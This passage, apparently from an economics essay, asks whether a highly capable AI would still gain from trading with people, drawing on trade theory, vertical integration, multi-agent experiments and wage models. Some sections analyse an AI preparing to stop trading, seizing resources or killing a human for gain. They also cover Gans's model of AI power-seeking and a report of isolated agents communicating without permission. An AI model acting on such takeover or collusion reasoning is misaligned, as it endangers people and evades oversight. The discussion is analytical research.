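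Instead of using these models, other economists compare how countries' incomes moved as their trade changed. *Comment on "The Forsaken Road"* (2026), which is about the American embargo on Cuba, uses an estimate by James Feyrer that implies a long-run elasticity of income to trade of 1.26. By that estimate, a country whose trade falls by 10 percent as a share of its economy would become about 12 percent poorer. The relationship cannot hold down to zero trade, because a country without trade would then have no income. Such comparisons also cannot easily separate the effect of specializing from the effects of the technology, investment and ideas that come with trade.

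Published estimates of the gains from trade for the United States range from under 1 percent to more than 20 percent. *The US Gains from Trade*, a review (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare 2018), found a range of 2 to 8 percent of GDP. The lower figures may be more accurate for a country that could replace most imports at a modest cost, and the higher ones for a country that depends on foreign inputs its own industries cannot easily supply.

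### Large and small economies

Economists disagree far less about which countries would lose more. In most of these calculations, a large, diversified economy loses less by ending trade than a small one does, because it already has home suppliers for most of what it uses. The estimates by Boehm and colleagues imply that Jordan would lose about two-thirds of its consumption and Malta three-quarters, compared with 22 percent for the United States. But a larger economy can sometimes lose more. In a version where industries benefit from growing larger, some more than others, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put the loss at 17.6 percent for Germany and 4.7 percent for Greece. In that model, trade helps a country more if it draws workers into the industries that benefit most from growth than if it draws them away.

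An AI that bought all its chips, electricity and repairs from people would resemble Malta. One that owned chip factories and power stations, and could do nearly every kind of work itself, would be more like the United States or an even more self-sufficient country. If it made 99 percent of what it used, the simple formula with an elasticity of 5 would put its gains from trade at 0.2 percent. If the remaining 1 percent were hard to replace, with an elasticity of one-half, the gains would be 2 percent. The formula is least reliable for an input with no substitute, since a data center that buys only its cooling pumps from people still shuts down without them.

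The loss from leaving trade is also larger at first than it is later. Boehm and colleagues found that a country suddenly cut off from all trade consumes less for some years than it eventually will, because it must build up domestic firms to replace its imports. An AI that planned to stop trading could avoid part of that early loss by building the replacements while people were still selling to it.

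## When producers make their own inputs and when they buy them

An AI might build its own chip factories to prepare to do without people, or for the same reasons that companies make things they could buy. Vertical integration means that one firm carries out successive stages of production instead of buying from other firms, as when a bakery mills its own flour. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, estimate that transactions inside American firms are worth about as much as those between buyers and sellers in markets. Economists explain which inputs firms make and which they buy partly by the size of the market and partly by the cost of making and enforcing contracts.

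### Stigler's life cycle of an industry

Stigler treated a firm as a set of functions, such as storing materials, making parts, assembling them and selling the product. Each function has its own cost curve. As output rises, some functions cost less per unit, often because they need expensive equipment, and others cost more, often because managers have more to coordinate.

Stigler used this picture to solve a puzzle in Smith's theorem. If a finer division of labor always lowered costs, the largest firm in every industry could undersell its rivals and become a monopoly. Stigler answered that firms don't grow that large because some of their functions become more costly as output grows. A small firm can still benefit from large-scale production of a part by buying the part from a specialist that supplies the whole industry.

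Suppose several bicycle makers each build 10,000 bicycles a year, and each bicycle needs one set of gears. Gear-making machinery costs $300,000 a year however much it produces, and labor and materials add $70 per set. A maker that produces its own gears pays $100 per set. Doubling its output would cut that to $85, but if running the larger factory adds $25 to the cost of assembling each bicycle, the maker is better off staying small.

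A specialist could spread the cost of the machinery over several makers' orders. But buying also has costs, because each maker has to find a supplier, agree on terms, ship the gears and check them. Suppose these add $20 per set.

| Bicycle makers supplied | Specialist's cost per set | Cost including the $20 | Cost of making gears in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $85 | $105 | $100 |
| 3 | $80 | $100 | $100 |
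| 10 | $73 | $93 | $100 |

If there are only two makers, each should produce its own gears, but if there are ten, they should buy them from a specialist. The first specialist has no rivals, but it cannot charge more than $80 per set, because the makers would go back to producing their own. As the industry grows further, it can support several specialists, and competition pushes the price toward their costs.

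Stigler inferred from this that industries go through a life cycle. A young industry often needs materials and machines that nobody sells, so its firms make them. They may also have to train their own workers and find their own customers. As the industry grows, outside specialists take over many of these tasks. When it declines, it has too little business to support the specialists, and the surviving firms take the work back. In the example, this would happen when only two bicycle makers were left.

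De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, formalized the theory in a model where part of every purchased input goes to waste, so a firm that buys ten units may be able to use only nine. Specializing and trading is efficient if the waste is small enough and the industry has roughly the right number of firms making each input. Even then, the firms may not gain, because their larger output lowers the price of the final product. They may also fail to switch, because no specialist will set up while every bicycle maker produces its own gears, and bicycle makers won't close their gear shops until they have a specialist to buy from.

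The life cycle also depends on competition among suppliers. Growth leads producers to buy more of their inputs, as Stigler predicted, if new suppliers can enter freely and compete, but it can lead them to make more of their own if entry is restricted or suppliers collude. Suppose each of the ten makers expands to 12,000 bicycles, so that producing its own gears costs $95 per set. Competing specialists could supply the gears for $92.50, including the $20. If specialists colluded to keep their price at $80, buying would cost $100, so the makers would produce their own.

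### Evidence for and against the life cycle

Stigler's main statistics cover American manufacturing companies with more than one plant. In 1919, 602 of 4,635 such companies, or 13.0 percent, had a plant that made another plant's raw material. In 1937, 565 of 5,625 did, or 10.0 percent. The decline fits his theory, but he admitted it was not conclusive. Multi-plant companies had probably become more important, so integrated companies might have produced a larger share of output despite being a smaller share of these companies.

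He also compared industries by the ratio of value added to sales, where value added is a plant's sales minus the cost of the materials it buys. A high ratio suggests that a plant carries out more stages of production itself. In 1939, the 17 industries with the highest ratios averaged 16,540 wage-earners, compared with 44,449 for the 17 with the lowest. This too fits the theory, although the ratio also depends on how expensive an industry's raw materials are.

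His case histories show the process more clearly. American cotton mills at first built and repaired their machines in their own workshops. Textile machinery later became a separate industry, and its firms gave up sidelines such as making locomotives and designing mills. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms took on new products, including paper machinery and refrigerators. They became less specialized, although most of these products were new lines of business, not inputs they had once bought.

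Specialization went further still in Birmingham, England, where about 5,800 people made guns in 1861. The master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from independent workshops, then sent the parts to a long series of craftsmen who each did one task, such as hardening the metal or engraving it. Stigler cited Birmingham's gun trade against economists who assumed that dealings between firms are expensive and dealings within them are free. But American production methods later transformed gun-making, and he suspected that Birmingham's system had left too little room for technical experiments.

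*Vertical Integration and Market Structure* (Bresnahan and Levin, 2012) reviews later tests, whose results conflict. Thomas Holmes found in 1999 that American factories bought a larger share of their inputs where more people nearby worked in the same industry, as Stigler would expect. David Levy, comparing industries in 1984, found more integration where demand was growing faster, the opposite of what Stigler's life-cycle theory predicts. Bresnahan and Levin warn that industries differ in too many ways for such comparisons to settle the question.

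### The cost of relying on contracts

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A firm will therefore make an input if organizing the work internally costs less than buying the input. Oliver Williamson and others later asked which purchases are likely to be costly. They started from the fact that no contract covers everything that might happen. These gaps matter little for office paper, since an unhappy buyer can go elsewhere, but much more when one side has made an investment that is worth less outside the relationship.

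Suppose a gear specialist spends $300,000 on machinery that fits only one maker's bicycles. The bicycle maker can then demand a lower price, knowing that the specialist has no other customer. The specialist can likewise demand a higher price if the maker has no other source of gears. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The specialist may not invest if it fears this, and owning the gear factory is one way for the bicycle maker to avoid the problem. Ownership also has drawbacks, including weaker incentives for employees and slower decisions in a large organization.

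Scott Masten tested this idea in 1984 on an aerospace project that needed nearly two thousand inputs. Bresnahan and Levin report that the contractor made more than 90 percent of the inputs that were both complex and useful to no other buyer, but less than 1 percent of the simple inputs that other buyers could also use.

The wider evidence is mostly consistent with this. Lafontaine and Slade found five studies of specialized physical equipment. All five associated it with more integration, and three of the results were statistically significant. Six of seven studies of specialized skills and knowledge found the same association. The results were so consistent that Lafontaine and Slade wondered whether studies confirming the theory were easier to publish. Few of the studies measured how much integration saved. One exception, by Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman, found that U.S. airlines were more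 likely to own their regional partners on routes with bad weather, where schedules often need sudden changes. The partners they owned had fewer delays than independent ones, particularly on bad-weather days.

### How market size and contracting costs fit together

Masten counted an input as specialized if only one company used it. But Bresnahan and Levin point out that an input may have only one user because the market is small. If a market has room for only one gear specialist and one bicycle maker, each depends on the other and can hold it up for better terms. Once the market grows enough to support many of both, either side can find another partner, so growth can lower the cost of relying on a contract as well as the cost of making the gears.

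Coal-fired power stations show the effect. Paul Joskow found that stations in the eastern United States, which had several coal suppliers within reach, signed fairly short contracts. Stations in the West had fewer suppliers, and their contracts could last fifteen years or more. Most stations did not buy mines, so a long contract can often replace ownership.

In the bicycle example, market size matters only if contracting costs are low enough. If dealing with a supplier adds $6 per set instead of $20, two makers are enough to support a specialist. If it adds $30 or more, no number of makers is enough, because sharing the machinery can never save a maker more than $30 per set.

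Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, used a similar combination to explain the rise of the large American corporation. In the early nineteenth century, merchants trading many kinds of goods connected small producers with scattered customers. Railroads, the telegraph and rising incomes then made mass production profitable. The markets of the time could not coordinate a fast, steady flow of materials through several stages, so managers inside large firms did it instead. The business historian Alfred Chandler made this change famous in *The Visible Hand* (1977).

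Langlois argues that the integrated corporation was a temporary solution. Markets and the institutions that support them developed more slowly than technology but eventually caught up, and by the late twentieth century firms were handing many stages of production back to specialists. He doesn't predict that large integrated firms will disappear. In the 1980s, for example, Nicolas Hayek assembled one from the fragments of the Swiss watch industry, because Japanese electronic watches had made the industry's mechanical skills obsolete and it had to reorganize quickly. On this account, a sudden change in technology can make integration worthwhile even in an old industry with many suppliers.

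### AI developers' chips, data centers and energy

By the end of 2025, the leading AI developers were making some of their inputs and buying others. Google had designed its own AI chips for about a decade and ran its own data centers, but it paid outside companies to manufacture the chips. OpenAI had rented computers from Microsoft as it grew. In October 2025, it announced that it would design its own chips with the chip company Broadcom. That same month, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and in November it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack.

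Technology companies have also both bought energy and moved to produce their own. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines at its data center in Memphis. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centers.

Stigler's theory explains well why some chip designers pay other firms to manufacture their chips. A chip factory is extremely expensive, and one factory can serve many designers. Bresnahan and Levin describe how chip design and manufacturing separated once engineers created a standard way to pass designs from one firm to another. Companies whose chips sold in small numbers could then share a factory, while Intel, whose processors sold in huge numbers, continued to design and manufacture its own.

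Stigler's account of young industries fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well. They began by renting computers, because other companies had already built chips and data centers for other uses, and moved toward designing or building their own as they grew. One reason may be the price of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Its gross margin was about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, meaning the direct cost of its products was about a quarter of what customers paid. German steel companies faced a similar choice after coal producers formed a cartel in 1893, and Stigler recounts that many bought their own mines to escape its prices.

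Contracting costs better explain the energy deals. A power plant built for one data center is worth less without it, and the data center may have no quick replacement for the power. A long contract or common ownership protects both investments. But shortages could also explain much of what the developers did, and there are too few deals to tell which cause mattered most.

### Self-supply as evidence of motive

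These reasons for self-supply apply even to a producer that has no interest in controlling anyone. Lafontaine and Slade concluded that most decisions to integrate are efficient for consumers as well as for the firms. Several American states restricted oil refiners from running their own gas stations because they feared the refiners would drive out independent dealers. Three studies of such restrictions found higher prices, higher costs or shorter opening hours.

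Integration can also protect a firm's market power. Stigler's example was the Aluminum Company of America, which made its own cable. This let it sell aluminum cable cheaply enough to compete with copper while charging more for aluminum where buyers had fewer alternatives. He also thought integration might keep out new competitors, who would need the money and knowledge to enter several stages of production at once.

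Building its own chips or power stations therefore does not show that an AI seeks domination. Comparing its costs with the price of buying would give better evidence. If a bicycle maker spends $100 making gears that it could reliably buy for $93, it is paying $7 for something other than gears. Even then, it may only want protection from hold-up or shortages, as the western power stations did when they signed long coal contracts.

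An AI that made its own inputs, for whatever reason, would lose less if trade with people ended, especially if its own copies could run what it built.

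## Division of labor among copies of one AI

A bicycle maker that stops buying gears has to find people who can make them, whereas an AI could start another copy of itself. The third premise of the case for trade is that copies would not give the AI the same gains as trading with people.

A person has only one lifetime of working hours, so a plumber needs other people to paint, bake and brew. An AI's working hours depend on its hardware. With enough processors, one copy could design gears while a second negotiated for steel and a third kept the accounts. Each copy would specialize, and the AI as a whole would supply itself.

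The size of the market still limits how narrowly the copies can specialize, but much of the demand now comes from the AI itself. A copy that only diagnoses faulty cooling pumps is worth running if the AI owns enough pumps to keep it busy. An AI with more hardware can run more projects at once, which creates more work for each kind of specialist.

Copies of one AI have little need to save learning time, but they have other reasons to specialize. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once and takes one step at a time. If one copy reads only pump records and works on the pumps while another reads contracts, neither loses time switching tasks.

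### An AI is not a fixed-size trader

In online debates about AI risk, critics of the case for trade argue that comparative advantage fails for an AI because its workforce can grow, whereas England in Ricardo's example had a fixed number of workers. A person whose only goal was to compute prime numbers would want others to grow his food, because every hour of farming would be an hour taken from computing. An AI with the same goal could run a power station and use the electricity to power more copies of itself, which might leave it with more time for prime numbers than before.

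In another version of the argument, two castaways are on an island with just enough food for two. If both are human, they do best by dividing up the work. If one can split into two, and each half is more productive than the human, it would gain by killing the human and giving the human's food to its second half.

Strictly speaking, the theorem of comparative advantage still holds. The AI has a fixed number of processors on any given day, so there are prices at which both sides gain from trade. Over a longer period, however, the AI can use energy and materials to add copies of itself, so it has to compare what people would produce with those resources against what the additional copies would produce.

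The critics' argument also assumes that the AI can quickly get hardware for new copies. Until it can, it resembles Ricardo's fixed-size trader and may gain by hiring people. The argument further assumes that the AI can use other people's resources without buying them. The second castaway owns his food, and a partner who respected that would have to buy it. Copying gives the AI a use for other people's resources, but that doesn't mean it would gain more by taking them than by paying for them.

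### What copies cannot supply

Copying replaces labor and skill. An AI with one excellent engineer can have a thousand, each with the same training and experience.

Copying an AI does not produce land, chips or energy, and every additional copy uses more of them. It does not produce legal permission either. A thousand copies of a nuclear engineer cannot open a reactor without a license, which only a government can grant. New copies also lack local knowledge, such as which road floods in spring or what a customer plans to order next year. The AI has to collect or buy that knowledge.

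An AI can get skill from copies of itself more easily than independent judgment. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. If a second reviewer also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, only one error in a hundred gets past both. An exact copy that reads the work in the same way misses the same errors as the first reviewer, so one in ten still gets through.

Outside trade therefore remains valuable for getting land, local knowledge and second opinions, though it won't always give people steady work. A landowner can sell a field only once. Sensors may gradually replace a resident's knowledge of the roads, and another company's AI might provide the second opinion.

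### Teams of copied minds

Writers considered economies of copied workers well before today's language models existed. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman discussed software that emulates a particular human brain. He argued that copies with shared values could form groups whose members would accept even their own deletion if it served the group. Such a group would need fewer resources to guard against disloyal members, which would give it an advantage over groups of ordinary people.

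Robin Hanson described an economy of such emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers there make many copies of a small number of very productive people, and of entire teams that have worked well together. Some copies exist only for a short task and then end or retire. But Hanson's copies still trade, because they belong to many competing groups rather than to a single owner.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies similar ideas to companies run by AI. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, and with copies of its chief executive in place of its 30,000 middle managers. A firm could afford to train an AI very deeply because it would spread the cost over thousands of copies. Its workers would not pursue their own interests at the firm's expense. This would also remove the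 hold-up problem inside the firm, since a gear-making copy would have no reason to demand a better price from a bicycle-making copy.

Computing would still be scarce. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for a single AI chief executive, because its decisions would be worth so much. Following Coase, he expects firms to grow much larger as coordinating work inside them becomes cheaper. He does not think one firm must take over the economy, because a planner needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide today. Differences in data would also keep firms separate. General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would lack the millions of hours of driving data that trained Tesla's software. Patel is only 25 percent sure that his essay is roughly right.

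*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes a much more automated future in which people keep a role for a while. Companies with AI managers still have human boards, and they employ people for some physical tasks until general-purpose robots become cheap.

### When teams of AI agents beat a single agent

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents divide up work. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organization, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team could not do better just by doing more work. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers.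 In others they reported to a manager, debated as equals, or did both.

| Task | Best team compared with a single agent | Worst team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, but crafting a wall in Minecraft is not. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies the company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

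Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all the tests. A single agent took 7 turns on a typical task and the most elaborate kind of team took 44, so much of the team's budget went to communication. Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. In a later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of the combinations on two of the tests, though they call it a practical rule rather than a universal law.

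Other comparisons with equal computing also favor the single agent or find no difference. *PACE* (2026) reviews an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents led debating teams by 2.3 to 3.5 points when they could think for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, or short pieces of text. The teams led by 7.7 points with only 100 tokens, but neither side could finish its reasoning within that limit. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, a worker and a critic only tied with a single agent on simulated household tasks, at 73.9 percent, even with two to three times as much computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

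An AI with idle hardware, however, can add copies without taking processors away from the original. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch. The agents all ran on the same model, their instructions differed only in an identification number, and none was in charge. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 with 8, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

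The agents also began to specialize, although nobody had assigned them roles. In groups of 128, they chose reviewers who had relevant experience and went back to the same ones later. In the group of 1,024, several agents took on merging other agents' code. This is direct evidence against the third premise, since copies with identical training divided the labor among themselves. But the eightfold increase from 128 agents to 1,024 added only 4 points.

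Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, put a lead agent in charge of a team and tested the team on 200 programs, including those five. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Adding workers to explore the program and plan kept helping up to 16 workers, the largest number tried. Adding workers to write code stopped helping after four, because they split the code into more files for the lead agent to put together. Adding checkers beyond four also helped little, because they found little new. On another set of tasks, where the agents received the program's layout in advance, delegating the writing of code was most useful.

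These results fit Becker and Murphy's view that coordination costs can limit specialization before the size of the market does. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which covers application development, each agent had the least text to process in teams of about eight. The best size depends on the task and on how the agents share their work. No experiment here compares using a team of copies with buying the same work from outsiders, which is the alternative that matters most for the case for trade.

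### Shared blind spots

Copies that work together can also become too similar. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents in several ways and set them tasks such as proving theorems and speeding up code for AI chips. An automatic scorer checked every solution, and only the best counted. On 10 of 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone. On all four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten smaller teams beat it by 8 to 30 percent.

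Agents in a team copy one another's successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's best solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team, but it draws a large one toward a single approach. Separate teams can try different approaches, and their advantage follows from a simple formula if scores are spread in a bell curve:

expected best score = μ + σ·a

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (how much scores vary), and a grows with the number of attempts, from 0 for one to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives about 82 for the best of 100 lone agents and about 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation.

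An AI can therefore get some variety from its own copies by having them work separately, but it needs a reliable way to pick the best result. If no automatic scorer exists and a copy has to judge the results, it may overlook the same flaws as the copies that produced the work.

That would be a reason to consult outsiders, but the evidence that mixed teams do better is weak so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of models on web research. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. People may differ from an AI in more useful ways than AI models differ from one another, but these experiments did not include people.

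### Whether an AI could control its delegates

An AI that hands work to other AIs may lose control of them. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this risk could keep an AI that wants resources from seizing power. He models an economy in which the powerful can take whatever they want from the weak. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible starts out with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

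By his definition, whoever switches on a new AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The new AI and its creator have different interests.
2. The new AI wants more resources than the creator, and everyone no stronger than the creator, have between them.
3. The new AI is stronger than its creator.

A specialist in gaining power meets all three. It would take the paperclip maker's resources and use them to gain more power, so the paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches on the power specialist. It switches on research specialists because they cannot take anything by force. Since the paperclip maker never becomes able to seize resources, it has to get them through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off.

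Identical goals would remove the first condition and the control problem with it. If a copy of the paperclip maker seized a steelworks, it would use the steel for paperclips, and the original would not care which of them made the paperclips. Gans argues that if an AI tried to write its own goal into a delegate, the delegate might never be sure it had enough power, so it would keep using resources that the original wanted for paperclips. This argument is weaker for an exact copy, which would weigh power against paperclips as the original would. Gans concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its goals, and he leaves open whether any AI could. Unlike Gans, Thompson assumes that a superintelligence is strong enough to control its subordinates.

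The agents studied by Zhan and colleagues specialized without anyone giving them different goals, which also casts doubt on Gans's first assumption. But whether copies share a goal depends on what the goal is. Two copies that want the world to contain more paperclips want the same thing, while two copies of Omohundro's chess robot, each of which wants to win games itself, would be rivals whenever they played each other. A copy that is trained further to become a specialist might also end up with a different goal.

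Giving agents the same instructions does not guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told agents to maximize their group's revenue, and the agents could help one another at no loss to themselves. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while those running on the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing made them more cooperative. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission. This is evidence that copies may coordinate without being asked.

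An AI that doubted its copies' loyalty would have a reason to buy some services from people, even at a higher price. A disloyal copy would be as capable as the original and know most of its secrets, whereas a human supplier would be much easier to replace.

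## What people could sell to an AI that is better at everything

The fourth premise of the case for trade is that people have something worth buying. They could offer an AI their work, or land, energy and other property. Their work could lose most of its value even while their property became more valuable.

### Scarce computing power

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) makes the best-known argument that human work would keep its value. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task. But running an AI takes computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use, and the world has only a limited amount of it at any time. Using AI for any job therefore has an opportunity cost.

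Suppose an AI doctor would produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, and a human doctor would produce only $200. The computing power needed to run the AI doctor for that hour could instead produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would add $800 of medical value but lose $2,000 of engineering value, so the human doctor should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at the job.

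Readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Noah Smith replies that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the cost of diverting AI from its best use keeps rising. If average output reached $10 million per person, he suggests, the rich would readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

When Noah Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires a limit on the amount of AI that does not also limit people. Horses were good at pulling things, but they had no such protection, because they used city land and human time that became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. People and AI both need energy, and Smith concedes that AI's owners might bid up its price until other people could not afford food, though he expects governments to prevent this.

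### An AI that wants only prime numbers

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at everything this involves, including maintaining its own computers. Time hardly limits it, because it can run more copies of itself. Its binding constraint, the scarce input that limits how much more it can do, is more likely to be chips or energy.

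People keep a comparative advantage only if their upkeep uses little of whatever resource most limits the AI. They need energy to live, but not AI chips. Suppose servicing a rack of servers takes the AI one GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) and one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person can do the job without chips but needs 10 kilowatt-hours' worth of food, heating and other upkeep.

| | Price of a GPU-hour | Price of a kilowatt-hour | Cost if the AI does the job | Cost of a person's upkeep |
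|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 100 | 1 | 101 | 10 |
| Energy is scarce | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1,000 |

The AI hires a person when chips are scarce and does the job itself when energy is scarce, even though the person's skill doesn't change. Hiring saves one GPU-hour but uses nine more kilowatt-hours, so it is worthwhile only if a GPU-hour is worth more than nine kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein think that an AI short of chips might compensate people generously with energy or vaccine formulas, no matter how intelligent it became.

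There is some reason to expect chips to be the scarcer input. Noah Smith points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be raising the cost of making chips.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Steve Newman asked why an owner who cared only about wealth would not put every spare resource into more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and farm robots could clear building sites. Smith answered that people can build only so much computing power at a given moment, but that the long run depends on technology. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if a natural bottleneck or a legal cap on electricity for data centers limited the resources going into AI, though Newman did not expect a serious natural bottleneck.

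Newman seems to be right over a long enough period. A price of 100 for a GPU-hour is a strong reason to make more chips, and each new chip makes computing power less scarce and electricity scarcer. Chips could still be the binding constraint for many years if factories are slow to build. A cap on data centers would have a similar effect, but only while governments could enforce it.

### A ceiling on wages

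When chips are scarce in the example, any wage between 10 and 101 leaves both sides better off. A person cannot live on less than 10, and the AI would rather do the job itself than pay more than 101. Better robots and software would lower that upper limit. If the AI needed only a twentieth as much computing power and electricity for the job, its own cost would fall to 5.05. It would then pay a person no more than 5.05, which is less than the 10 the person needs to live.

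Comparative advantage means people can always find some work an AI would pay them for, but the pay may not cover their food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there would be. If Noah Smith is right that AI's time becomes more valuable as AI improves, the wage could recover. In this case, the price of a GPU-hour would have to double relative to the price of electricity before the AI would pay 10.

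Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derived a similar ceiling for a whole economy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. In his model, once the economy has enough computing power to automate everything essential to growth, wages obey a simple rule:

wage ≤ A·α

Employers would pay a person at most A·α, where α is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work a person can do and A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce. Above that wage, they would use computers instead. Wages do not fall to zero, because each worker frees computing power for other uses. But A and α settle at fixed values, so wages stop rising even as the economy keeps growing.

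Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. The economy can keep growing only if bottleneck work expands, and a fixed number of people cannot keep supplying more of it, so computers eventually do it too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it pays less than the ceiling, because otherwise employers would automate it.

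Computers could do nearly every kind of work without contradicting Ricardo's theorem. The AI economy would be like a Portugal so large that England could not supply all its cloth, so it would still make some itself. Competition among many AI employers would push the server technician's wage up toward 101, while a single AI with no rivals could hire the technician for little more than 10.

Even with competitive wages, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. At that point, the work of ten billion people would be worth about one part in 10^26 of the total.

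Workers as a group would still earn more than they did before AGI, according to Restrepo. They could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there, so in a competitive market they would not earn less by staying in the economy with AI. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the separate economy also needed land and energy, its members would have to buy them at prices the AI economy had bid up.

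Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. They point out that materials such as rare earths could stay scarce whatever AI can do. Restrepo also compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

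### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of this happening within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. A wage is below subsistence if a person cannot live on it. His reasoning starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

L is labor, including the labor of AI, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. A now stands for the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and each is the share of output that goes to the input it applies to. The wage is labor's share of output, a·Y, divided by the amount of labor, L.

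Suppose c is 0.1, and that labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. Output grows only about five-hundredfold, because the land is more crowded. The wage therefore halves. Technology would have to double output to restore the wage.

Barnett thinks technology might well keep ahead of crowding for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When only people worked, starvation set a floor under wages, because a wage too low to live on eventually reduced the number of workers. An AI that can run on less energy than a person needs would remove that floor.

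These odds are one person's judgment, and other economists judge differently. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's model, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed whether real wages would be higher a hundred years after AGI than they are today. Benzell put the chance at 71 percent. Fradkin would not say which outcome was more likely, because the answer depends on the path the economy takes.

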